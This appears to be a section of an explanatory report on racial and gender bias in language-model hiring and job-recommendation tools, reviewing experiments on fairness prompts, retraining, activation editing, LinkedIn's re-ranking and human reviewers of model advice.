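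With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the main tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

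Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap found with Meta's text disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For that condition, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

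The stricter cut-off may be part of the explanation, since it puts more applicants near the borderline, where even a small preference can change a yes/no answer. The instructions may therefore have worked less well in the simple prompts than the results suggested. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation. Since every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, the experiment cannot show how large the gaps would have been without one, or whether the instructions contributed to them.

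The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the implied identity changed, and its reasoning never mentioned identity. A recruiter who reads one explanation at a time will see plausible comments about the applicant's experience. The bias is visible only when someone compares decisions on matched applications.

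Prompting models for an explanation does not reliably reduce bias either. When Tan and colleagues had their 18 models write two or three sentences before each decision, the average gap between groups rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both tests. Some models improved and others got worse, but there was no statistically significant overall trend.

### Results that depend on the model

The Japanese experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than those Karvonen and Marks tested. Its unusually explicit instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The preference for women became somewhat weaker in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but slightly stronger in Llama 3.3 70B, and it remained statistically significant in all five models. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction failed, but they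 tested only one wording, and their estimate is also compatible with a reduction of up to 0.068 points, about two fifths of the original gap.

Assigning the model a role with fairness training also had mixed effects. In Keita and colleagues' salary experiment, switching from the ordinary recruiter role to a senior role with fairness training reduced the gap in favour of men by $143 to $301 for three models, but increased it by $213 for Mistral and $633 for Llama. The roles also differed in experience and working methods, so these changes cannot be attributed to the mention of fairness training alone.

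For job recommendation, Rotar and colleagues tried three instructions on small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The first described the model as an unbiased recommender. The second asked it to reflect on possible biases and to be fair to every group. The third told it not to be biased on a named attribute, either gender or age. The table shows SNSR based on the Jaccard index, where lower values are better.

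| Model and attribute | No instruction | Unbiased role | General instruction | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama, gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral, gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Gemma, age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama, age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral, age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

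The instructions reduced the age disparity in eight of nine cases but increased the gender disparity in seven of nine. All three instructions roughly tripled Gemma's gender disparity. Llama with the general instruction had the best result. Its age disparity on the related measure SNSV fell 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054.

An instruction may help when the disparity is large and do harm when there is little to correct, perhaps because it draws the model's attention to gender. With three models and 300 users, this is only a guess. As explained earlier, both measures can also improve while the groups' lists still differ.

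Llama's improvement probably cost some accuracy. Rotar and colleagues compared the recommended job titles with jobs the users had actually applied for. For the four age roles, such as "a college student", the match was about 11% worse with the general instruction than without it. (The column headings of the accuracy table conflict with the study's text. This figure follows the text, and the headings would imply a larger loss.)

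### Overcorrection

An attempt to prevent bias against a group can produce a preference for it. This overcorrection can arise in training, before the user writes any instruction. Tamkin and colleagues suggest this could have happened in Claude 2.0 because the people who rated its answers had different preferences from the average American, or because the model learned too broad a lesson from examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

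The wording of a job advertisement may also have this effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when the advertisement used inclusive language, most of the open models tested scored non-white candidates higher than white ones, by up to 2.03 points in Gemma 3. In the Meta experiment, by contrast, deleting the diversity phrases made little difference. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so an employer cannot assume that either result applies to its own advertisements.

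Telling a model to be fair can make it overcorrect. Rotar and colleagues saw this most clearly in a parallel test on news, where the instruction increased the effect of gender on the recommendations. When they told a model not to be biased with regard to gender and referred to the user as "her", it recommended more stories about women's sports and achievements. The recommendations for "him" and "them" hardly changed. In job recommendation, a similar effect might lead a model to suggest women's leadership programmes to someone who wanted a job as an accountant, but the researchers could not measure this because job titles rarely contain gendered words.

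Ambiguity may be part of the problem, since "be fair" can mean that the model should ignore gender or that it should make up for past disadvantage. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole problem, because the general instruction in the job experiment prohibited bias "toward or against any group" and Gemma's gender disparity still rose.

People also disagree about whether a preference for a disadvantaged group is a fault. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener should not favour any group, including a disadvantaged one. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* calls the question contested, but warns that such a preference may create legal risk for an employer. Tamkin and colleagues leave the choice to companies and governments, and offer their instructions as a way to control how strongly a model favours a group. That control is less useful if the same instruction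 strengthens a preference in one model and weakens it in another.

### When an instruction is worth using

If the employer doesn't need the model to use a detail, such as a name, deleting it is better than telling the model to ignore it. Deletion works the same way in every model and cannot cause overcorrection. A recruiter can restore the name once the model has finished.

Some identifying details have to stay in an application because an applicant may mention a disability to explain a gap in employment, or a college or volunteer role may be relevant to the job. Instructing the model to be fair is worth trying in these cases because it takes almost no effort and sometimes helps a great deal, as it did with age in Llama. The instruction should state exactly what the model must disregard and that it must not favour or penalise anyone on that basis, although neither precaution guarantees success.

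The employer then needs to run matched applications with and without the instruction, using the real company text, job description and cut-off. If the gap shrinks and the model still rates stronger candidates higher, the instruction is worth keeping. If the gap grows or changes direction, the employer should remove the instruction or try another wording. The employer should repeat the test for each new version of the model, since the same wording had different effects in different models.

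Job seekers cannot run such a test, but they can leave out their name, gender and age when these are irrelevant to the question. Someone asking what salary to request for a marketing job in Denver can limit the question to the job and their experience.

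## Trials of retraining, internal editing and re-ranking

Anti-bias instructions can fail when a prompt contains a real company's details, and deleting names leaves other clues to an applicant's identity. A company that controls the model, or the software around it, can also retrain the model on different examples, edit the model's activations while it processes an application, or reorder the results before a recruiter sees them.

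### Training on copies with the identity swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples, in which a different word or name signals the protected attribute. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing gendered pronouns to balance a dataset. For a screening model, the developer would:

1. take a past application and the answer the model should learn, such as "interview"
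2. copy the application, change the name and pronouns, and keep the same answer
3. train the model on both versions.

In the earlier example, recruiters interviewed 20% of male applicants and 12% of equally qualified women. The augmented data includes every application once under a man's name and once under a woman's name. The interview rate is therefore the same for both (16% if equal numbers of men and women applied), and the name no longer helps the model predict the decision.

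However, the gender-swapped copies keep the recruiters' decisions, so a woman they unfairly rejected now also appears as a rejected man. If both versions mention a women's chess club, the model can still learn to penalise the club. Augmentation therefore works best on the cues the developer thinks to swap.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, tested the method by tuning Llama 2 to rank vacancies using real application histories from CareerBuilder, collected in 2012. The records did not state users' sex or race, so the researchers inserted first names that signalled them. They also trained a small network to guess each user's group from the order of the ranked items, and used it to choose which names to put in the copies.

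Their accuracy measure, NDCG, is higher when the jobs a user actually applied for appear nearer the top. Unfairness is the average distance between each group's accuracy and the mean of all groups:

*U* = (1/|*S*|) Σ |NDCG(*s*) − mean NDCG|,

where *S* is the set of groups. The table shows results for the top five jobs.

| Training method | Unfairness, gender | Unfairness, race | Accuracy, gender test | Accuracy, race test |
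|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a stronger model | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.610 | 0.545 |
| Less weight on popular jobs | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.641 | 0.669 |
| Learned fairness prompt | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.625 | 0.540 |
| Copies with labels such as "male" | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Copies with selected names | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.637 | 0.675 |

Copies with selected names had 14% less unfairness by gender and 19% less by race than copies with explicit labels, and lost about 1% of accuracy or less. For two groups, the unfairness measure *U* is half the difference in their accuracy, so men's and women's accuracy still differed by about 0.045.

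This comparison leaves out a model tuned on the same data with no fairness method, so it doesn't show how much unfairness the augmentation removed in total. Equal accuracy is also a weaker standard than giving everyone the same recommendations. A model could rank one suitable job first for men and a worse-paid suitable job first for women, and still be equally accurate for both.

Retraining can have side effects beyond the decisions it targets. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) warns that attempts to reduce bias can weaken a model's other abilities and, in severe cases, make it lose knowledge from pretraining. Ordinary tuning can also cause problems. In *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a product recommendation model relied on the task description compared with the user's history. The ratio rose from about 1:1 before tuning to 4.7:1 for toys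 and 6.6:1 for clothing. If the same happened with jobs, the recommendations would depend less on a person's work history. They studied fairness among products, so their results do not show whether men and women would be affected differently.

### A learned prefix that hides protected attributes

Retraining a whole model is expensive, and a developer may want to let each user choose which attributes to hide. *UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a prefix, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the user's input. The vectors fill positions in the input as words do, but they don't correspond to any actual words.

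Training is a contest between the prefix and a classifier, while the recommender itself stays fixed. The classifier tries to guess the user's gender, for example, from the recommender's internal representation of that user. The training procedure adjusts the prefix to make the guess harder without spoiling the recommendations, by minimising

recommendation loss − λ × classifier loss.

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. The procedure alternates between improving the prefix and retraining the classifier against it. A second small network can combine prefixes for several attributes, such as gender and age. A prefix of five vectors adds about 0.08% to the size of the recommender, a language model with 110 million parameters.

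Hua and colleagues tested the method on films and insurance, not jobs. They measured leakage with AUC, which is 50% if the classifier can only guess and 100% if it separates the two groups perfectly. When the model predicted the next film from a user's history, the prefix lowered AUC for gender from 75% to 54%, and the correct film came first in 27% of cases instead of 30%. For marital status in the insurance data, AUC fell from 76% to 50%, and the correct product came first in 81% of cases instead of 85%. Hiding age in the film data, however, slightly improved the accuracy of the first recommendation.

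A low AUC means that this kind of classifier can't detect the attribute, which is not quite the same as equal recommendations. The closest evidence on jobs comes from Xu and colleagues' comparison, which tested a learned fairness prompt, a method related to UP5. The prompt left more unfairness than augmentation did and was much less accurate in the race test.

### What preference training could add

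Post-training can widen hiring gaps, as *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found, so developers could also intervene there. One approach is to change the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness penalty to its training:

loss on human preferences + λ × violation of the fairness limit.

As long as the reward model exceeds the limit, the training procedure keeps raising λ, which increases the penalty. Developers can base the limit on equal rates overall, among people with the same outcome, or among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as education.

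Choi and colleagues prove that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer language model under certain conditions, and report less bias on several general benchmarks. On US census data about employment, their method reduced the gap in average predictions between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, with about the same accuracy. Adjusting the predictions after training reduced the gap only to 0.026. However, this test involved predicting census records, not choosing whom to interview.

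Developers who apply the method to hiring also need to be careful about its definition of fairness. The method equalises how well the reward model reproduces people's preferences for each group, so biased preferences cause the same problem as biased hiring records. If people prefer "reject" for qualified women and "interview" for equally qualified men, a reward model that reproduces both preferences perfectly still meets the method's fairness limit.

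Another problem is that when people disagree, a single reward model mostly learns the majority's view, as Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) show in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. In a controlled experiment, learning separate preferences reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But these are groups of people giving feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how a screener treats groups of applicants.

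Preference training is already used to match jobs and candidates, for example in *RankPO* (2025). A direct way to make it fairer would be to show the model the same application under two names and train it to prefer the same decision for both. There seems to be no published test of this on hiring decisions, so preference training remains a promising but unproven way to reduce bias in hiring.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

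Internal editing leaves the model's training alone and changes its activations as it reads. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which moves the part of an activation that signals race or gender to a neutral value. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on short texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
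2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers don't dominate. Then scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each average lies along that direction and take the midpoint, *b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*).
4. While the model reads a new application, replace each activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

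Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the group averages are (9, 8) and (1, 2). Their difference is (8, 6). If both numbers vary equally, the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 12 and 2 along it, so the midpoint is 7.

Suppose the same application produces the activation (10, 5) with a name from the first group and (2, −1) with a name from the second.

| | First name | Second name |
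|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (10, 5) | (2, −1) |
| Position along the direction | 11 | 1 |
| Change needed to reach 7 | −4 | +6 |
| Edited activation | (6.8, 2.6) | (6.8, 2.6) |

The edited activations are identical, so the name can no longer affect the decision through them. In a real model, the match is only approximate because a name changes activations in more than one direction. Karvonen and Marks made the edit for race and gender, in every layer and at every word or part of a word.

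They derived the directions from synthetic decisions that Tamkin and colleagues wrote, then tested them on real résumés with company descriptions. In four open models, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and typically to under one. The gaps had reached 11 points in the Meta test. All the prompts also contained an anti-bias instruction, so these results show the combined effect of editing and instructions.

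The next table shows the side effects of editing, with figures from before and after. The knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Model | Knowledge test | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 86.9%, 85.5% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 95.2%, 94.9% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
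| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 92.8%, 94.6% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 85.6%, 84.9% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Scores on the knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. When the component was set to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Zero can be far from the values a model normally produces, while the midpoint lies between two typical ones.

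Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates under realistic prompts mainly to bias correction, but this does not easily explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap in the main tests was 12 points. Closing a gap of that size between two equally sized groups by raising the less favoured one would raise the average by six points, and doing so for both race and gender would raise it by about 12 at most. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would need to reset the cut-off afterwards.

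### Weaker transfer in smaller models

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports an earlier, less successful experiment in editing two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models made yes/no decisions about invented applicants for university places and jobs. Each job profile contained only a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals.

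Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of an activation that represents race by finding the part that, when transferred from one applicant to another, changed the decision in the same way as changing the name. In Gemma, the best part they found had this effect about 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values in that part with the average across all races.

The bias score is the standard deviation of a model's decisions on the same profile under Asian, Black, Latino and white names, averaged over profiles. It is 0 if all four versions of a profile always get the same decision and 50 if two are always accepted and two rejected. Editing reduced Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 for university admissions (57%) and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring (38%). In hiring, Gemma accepted 69.5% of white and 62.0% of Black applicants before editing, and 66.0% and 67.5% afterwards. For Llama, editing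 reduced bias in admissions by 32% but did not reduce it in hiring.

Nguyen and Tan also applied the edit they had developed for Gemma's admissions decisions in other settings:

- For hiring, it worked well. The bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7, and the acceptance rate rose by only four points.
- For admissions profiles written as bulleted lists, the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the model now rejected almost everyone. Its acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%.
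- For profiles that stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation, including qualifications, worked almost as well.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately derived their directions from texts unlike their test résumés. Their edits may have transferred better because they used larger models, edited every layer instead of one, or made a narrower change. Nguyen and Tan changed about a quarter of the dimensions of Gemma's activations (500 of 2,048), which may have altered much besides race. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. An employer should therefore retest an edit after changing the prompt format, even if the model stays the same.

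### Whether editing also removes relevant information

A direction that separates two groups may also carry information about qualifications. Suppose an applicant has led an association of Black engineers, which suggests both her race and her ability to lead. If the model represents some of that ability along the race direction, the edit will remove that information too.

The size of the loss depends on how much the race direction overlaps with a direction for expertise. If their cosine similarity is *c*, moving an activation by δ along the race direction changes its position along the expertise direction by δ*c*. With an overlap of 0.2, the shifts of −4 and +6 in the worked example would change the two expertise scores by −0.8 and +1.2. These changes are desirable if the name caused the original difference, but not if experience did.

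Even a small overlap could matter, because a model's internal estimate of expertise can influence its hiring decisions and, as described earlier, varies by race and gender. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, moving Gemma-2-2B's activations along an expertise direction raised the share of candidates it recommended hiring from 50% to 75%, and moving them the other way lowered the share to 25%.

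Developers can check for lost information by training two classifiers on the edited activations, one to predict the protected attribute and another to predict something useful. The first classifier also shows whether the attribute survives in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses this test on a collection of short biographies, among other data, and varies how strongly its method removes the attribute. Developers can also check whether the attribute affects decisions at all by adding the direction to prompts and counting how many answers change, as *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does for credit decisions.

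The knowledge test and acceptance rates in Karvonen and Marks' experiment do not show whether an edited model still picks the better applicant. Castleman and colleagues' pairs of stronger and weaker résumés would be a better check. An employer may need to keep information about an applicant's disability to make accommodations.

### Re-ranking in LinkedIn's talent search

Re-ranking changes only the order of the results and leaves the model and its scores unchanged. The best-documented example in recruitment comes from LinkedIn and predates current language models. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company adjusted the lists of candidates it showed to recruiters.

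The method needs a target share for each group. LinkedIn used the gender distribution among all candidates who met the recruiter's search criteria. If *p* is a group's target share, the first *k* places should contain at least *pk* of its members, rounded down, and at most *pk*, rounded up. The software fills the list from the top:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum at this place, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group.
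2. Otherwise, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose six men and four women match a search, so the target shares are 60% and 40%.

| Place | By score | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.86 |
| 4 | Man, 0.89 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.86 | Woman, 0.84 |
| 6 | Woman, 0.84 | Man, 0.89 |
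| 7 | Man, 0.80 | Man, 0.80 |
| 8 | Woman, 0.78 | Woman, 0.78 |
| 9 | Man, 0.72 | Man, 0.72 |
| 10 | Woman, 0.70 | Woman, 0.70 |

At the third place, the minimum number of women is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, rounded down to one. No woman is on the list yet, so the software adds the highest-scoring woman. The minimum rises to two at the fifth place and three at the eighth.

If the recruiter contacts the first five candidates, their average score falls from 0.908 to 0.898, a loss of about 1%. The loss is larger when the groups' scores are further apart. If the best two women had scored 0.60 and 0.55, the average for the first five would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.788, or 12%. These calculations treat the scores as accurate. If the model scores women too low, the real loss is smaller.

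In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received re-ranked results. The share of searches in which every group met its minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. Geyik and colleagues also measured skew, the logarithm of a group's share of the first 100 places divided by its target share. For the less represented gender, the average skew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which is equivalent to going from about 77% to about 99% of its target share.

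The number of messages that recruiters sent, and the number that candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of its recruiting product. The experiment is strong evidence that re-ranking can change who appears in a list without deterring recruiters. It did not measure whether more women were hired.

Geyik and colleagues proved that the simple procedure always meets the minimums for up to three groups. With four or more, it can miss them, because several groups may be due another candidate at the same position in the ranking, which has room for only one. They also developed a version that meets the minimums for any number of groups by looking further ahead and moving candidates it has already placed. In simulations, the simple procedure kept the ranking closest to the original scores.

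LinkedIn later described a broader approach in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), which separates equal treatment by its models from wider goals for its products. The 2019 procedure would also work with a language model, since it needs only scores and group membership. It might reduce relevance less there, because language models often give several applicants the same round score, and tied applicants can be reordered without losing relevance.

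### Access, fairness criterion and side effects

Which remedy a company can use depends first on its access to the model.

| | Retraining | Internal editing | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights, training data and computing power | Activations while the model runs | Scores and each applicant's group |
| Criterion it serves | Same output after an identity swap, or another criterion set in training | Same output after an identity swap | Chosen group shares in the list |
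| Main side effects | Loss of accuracy or other abilities | Loss of relevant information, shifted acceptance rates | Some higher-scoring candidates move down |
| Best evidence on jobs or hiring | CareerBuilder histories, with inserted names | Real résumés in simulated hiring | Live experiment with recruiters |

Rotar and colleagues note that ordinary users can't apply augmentation or learned prefixes, because these methods require the model's weights and a lot of computing power. An employer who rents a closed model usually can't edit its activations either, though the developer could. Re-ranking is possible with almost any model that returns scores, but the employer has to know or infer each applicant's group, and employment law limits adjustments based on group membership.

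Re-ranking conflicts with the counterfactual fairness test, as do separate cut-offs for each group. In the example, the man who scored 0.89 drops from fourth place to sixth, while a woman with the same score would have come third. Whether this is fair depends on the target. LinkedIn's target is close to equal opportunity if everyone who meets the search criteria is equally qualified, but search criteria are usually only a rough filter.

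Internal editing has the best results so far in realistic hiring prompts for an employer who wants names to have no effect on decisions, provided the edited model can still identify stronger candidates. Re-ranking is a more direct remedy for a platform whose search results underrepresent qualified women. Geyik and colleagues see it as a safeguard that can work alongside changes to the model. A platform that uses both should correct the model first, since better scores may bring the list closer to its target, so re-ranking has to move fewer candidates.

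## Experiments on people who review model recommendations

An employer that cannot retrain or edit a model can still have a person check its recommendations, a safeguard the EU's AI Act also relies on. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Human review reduces bias only if reviewers overrule the model more often when it has treated someone unfairly. Experiments suggest that members of the public rarely do this, but the evidence on professional recruiters is more mixed.

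### Members of the public and simulated recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 US adults from the online platform Prolific choose applicants to interview. Most had little or no hiring experience. In each of four rounds, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then pick three candidates. Two of the five candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships signalled race. GPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from 40 other people to select four of similar quality for each job.

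Eight of the 16 occupations were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, that paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the other eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, that paid $30,000 to $35,000.

Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, the researchers showed them simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, while severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers used the average rates at which three real embedding models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates.

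The table compares how often the advice favoured white candidates with the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: choices | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
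| Moderate, for other candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, for other candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from it. They also mostly followed severely biased advice, but slightly less closely. Three of the eight comparisons between moderate bias and the neutral and no-advice rounds were not significant, so the estimates for moderate bias are less certain than they look.

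The 90% figure also overstates how much the shortlists changed. Wilson and colleagues discarded every round in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate (15% of the original rounds). Every remaining shortlist therefore contained three of the four qualified candidates, so participants could favour one group by at most two to one. When severe advice favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and a candidate from the other group about 55%, which is still an impact ratio of only 0.58.

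The four candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. The experiment is strong evidence that biased recommendations can decide the choice between similar candidates, but it does not show how often reviewers would pass over a clearly stronger applicant to follow one.

People can also take on a model's bias when they write career advice. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants wrote essays recommending an occupation for someone they had read about, and they always wrote the final text themselves. The recommended occupation matched a gender stereotype in 71.4% of essays written with a biased model, compared with 39.0% with a neutral model and 45.0% in the control group.

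### Bias tests, warnings and noticing the bias

Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy, an implicit association test. The test uses how quickly people sort words and pictures to estimate how strongly they associate, for example, white people with high status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants took the test either before or after they chose candidates.

Participants who took the test first tended to make less stereotypical choices. In high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher. In the Asian comparison, the main change was in low-status jobs, where they chose Asian candidates about 13 percentage points less often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The study also found no significant effect of the test on how closely people followed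 the recommendations, so the study is weak evidence for bias training as a remedy.

Distrusting the advice did not reliably protect participants either. Among those who later said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 points for severe bias that contradicted them. This exploratory analysis suggests that people may recognise bias that follows a familiar stereotype but miss other kinds.

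Noticing bias in a model's recommendations seems to help people resist it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people biased or unbiased hiring recommendations, and about 60% failed to notice the bias. According to Wilson and colleagues, people who did notice it relied on the advice less.

General warnings have had little effect. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, an experiment with AI rankings of applicants, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched more of the available information made better selections. Neither explaining the AI's possible shortcomings nor stressing that participants were responsible for the decision changed this relationship.

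### Professional recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed an arithmetic task and a lending game. The HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums.

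One group received no advice, and the other two received advice from random forests, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" version left out both attributes. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

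The professionals followed the fair and generic versions of the advice equally, but neither very closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed their gender bias. They favoured women without advice, neither gender with the fair version, and men with the generic version.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than excessive trust. But disagreeing often with a model corrects its bias only if the disagreements are mainly about the unfair decisions.

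Evidence from recruiters' ordinary work is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. A matching model (not a chat model) recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could check this list before searching the CV database themselves, or skip it.

The impact ratio for women was 0.70 for the top recommendations alone, 0.81 for the candidates whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list, and 0.85 when they checked it first. (The paper gives the difference between the last two as 0.063, but its own averages differ by 0.041.)

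For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71. The candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, which is a little over a quarter of the way from 0.71 to equal rates (a ratio of 1). The candidates they found afterwards in their own searches had a ratio of 0.88.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and recommendations together produce the fairest lists. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.79 supports the idea that recruiters partly corrected the model. The benefit of checking the list first is less certain, because recruiters chose when to do so and may have skipped it more often for some kinds of jobs than others. The ratio also covers everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the vacancy, so some of the gap may reflect differences in occupation.

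Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters could not easily have added women on purpose. They may have valued experience that the model underrated. The study also differed too much from Wilson and colleagues' experiment to attribute the better result to the recruiters' professional expertise. The Danish recruiters could search for other candidates, and their study concerned gender rather than race.

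Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when using higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved, and that this effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. Reviewers may have less reason to pay attention when a tool is usually right.

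### When overruling the recommendation makes hiring worse

Giving people more freedom to overrule a recommendation does not necessarily improve hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire anyone. New employees stayed about 25% longer after the companies introduced the test, so its ratings were informative.

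Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often 445 managers went against the test. If *G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts *h* and *n* mean hired and not hired, then

exception rate = [*Y*_h × *G*_n + *R*_h × (*G*_n + *Y*_n)] / maximum possible exceptions.

Suppose three green, two yellow and one red applicant compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The manager has passed over two green applicants for a yellow one, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring the red applicant and a yellow one would have produced seven exceptions, the most possible, so the exception rate is 2/7, or 29%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

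Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same location whose applicants had similar scores. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, their exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers, though only some of the companies recorded output.

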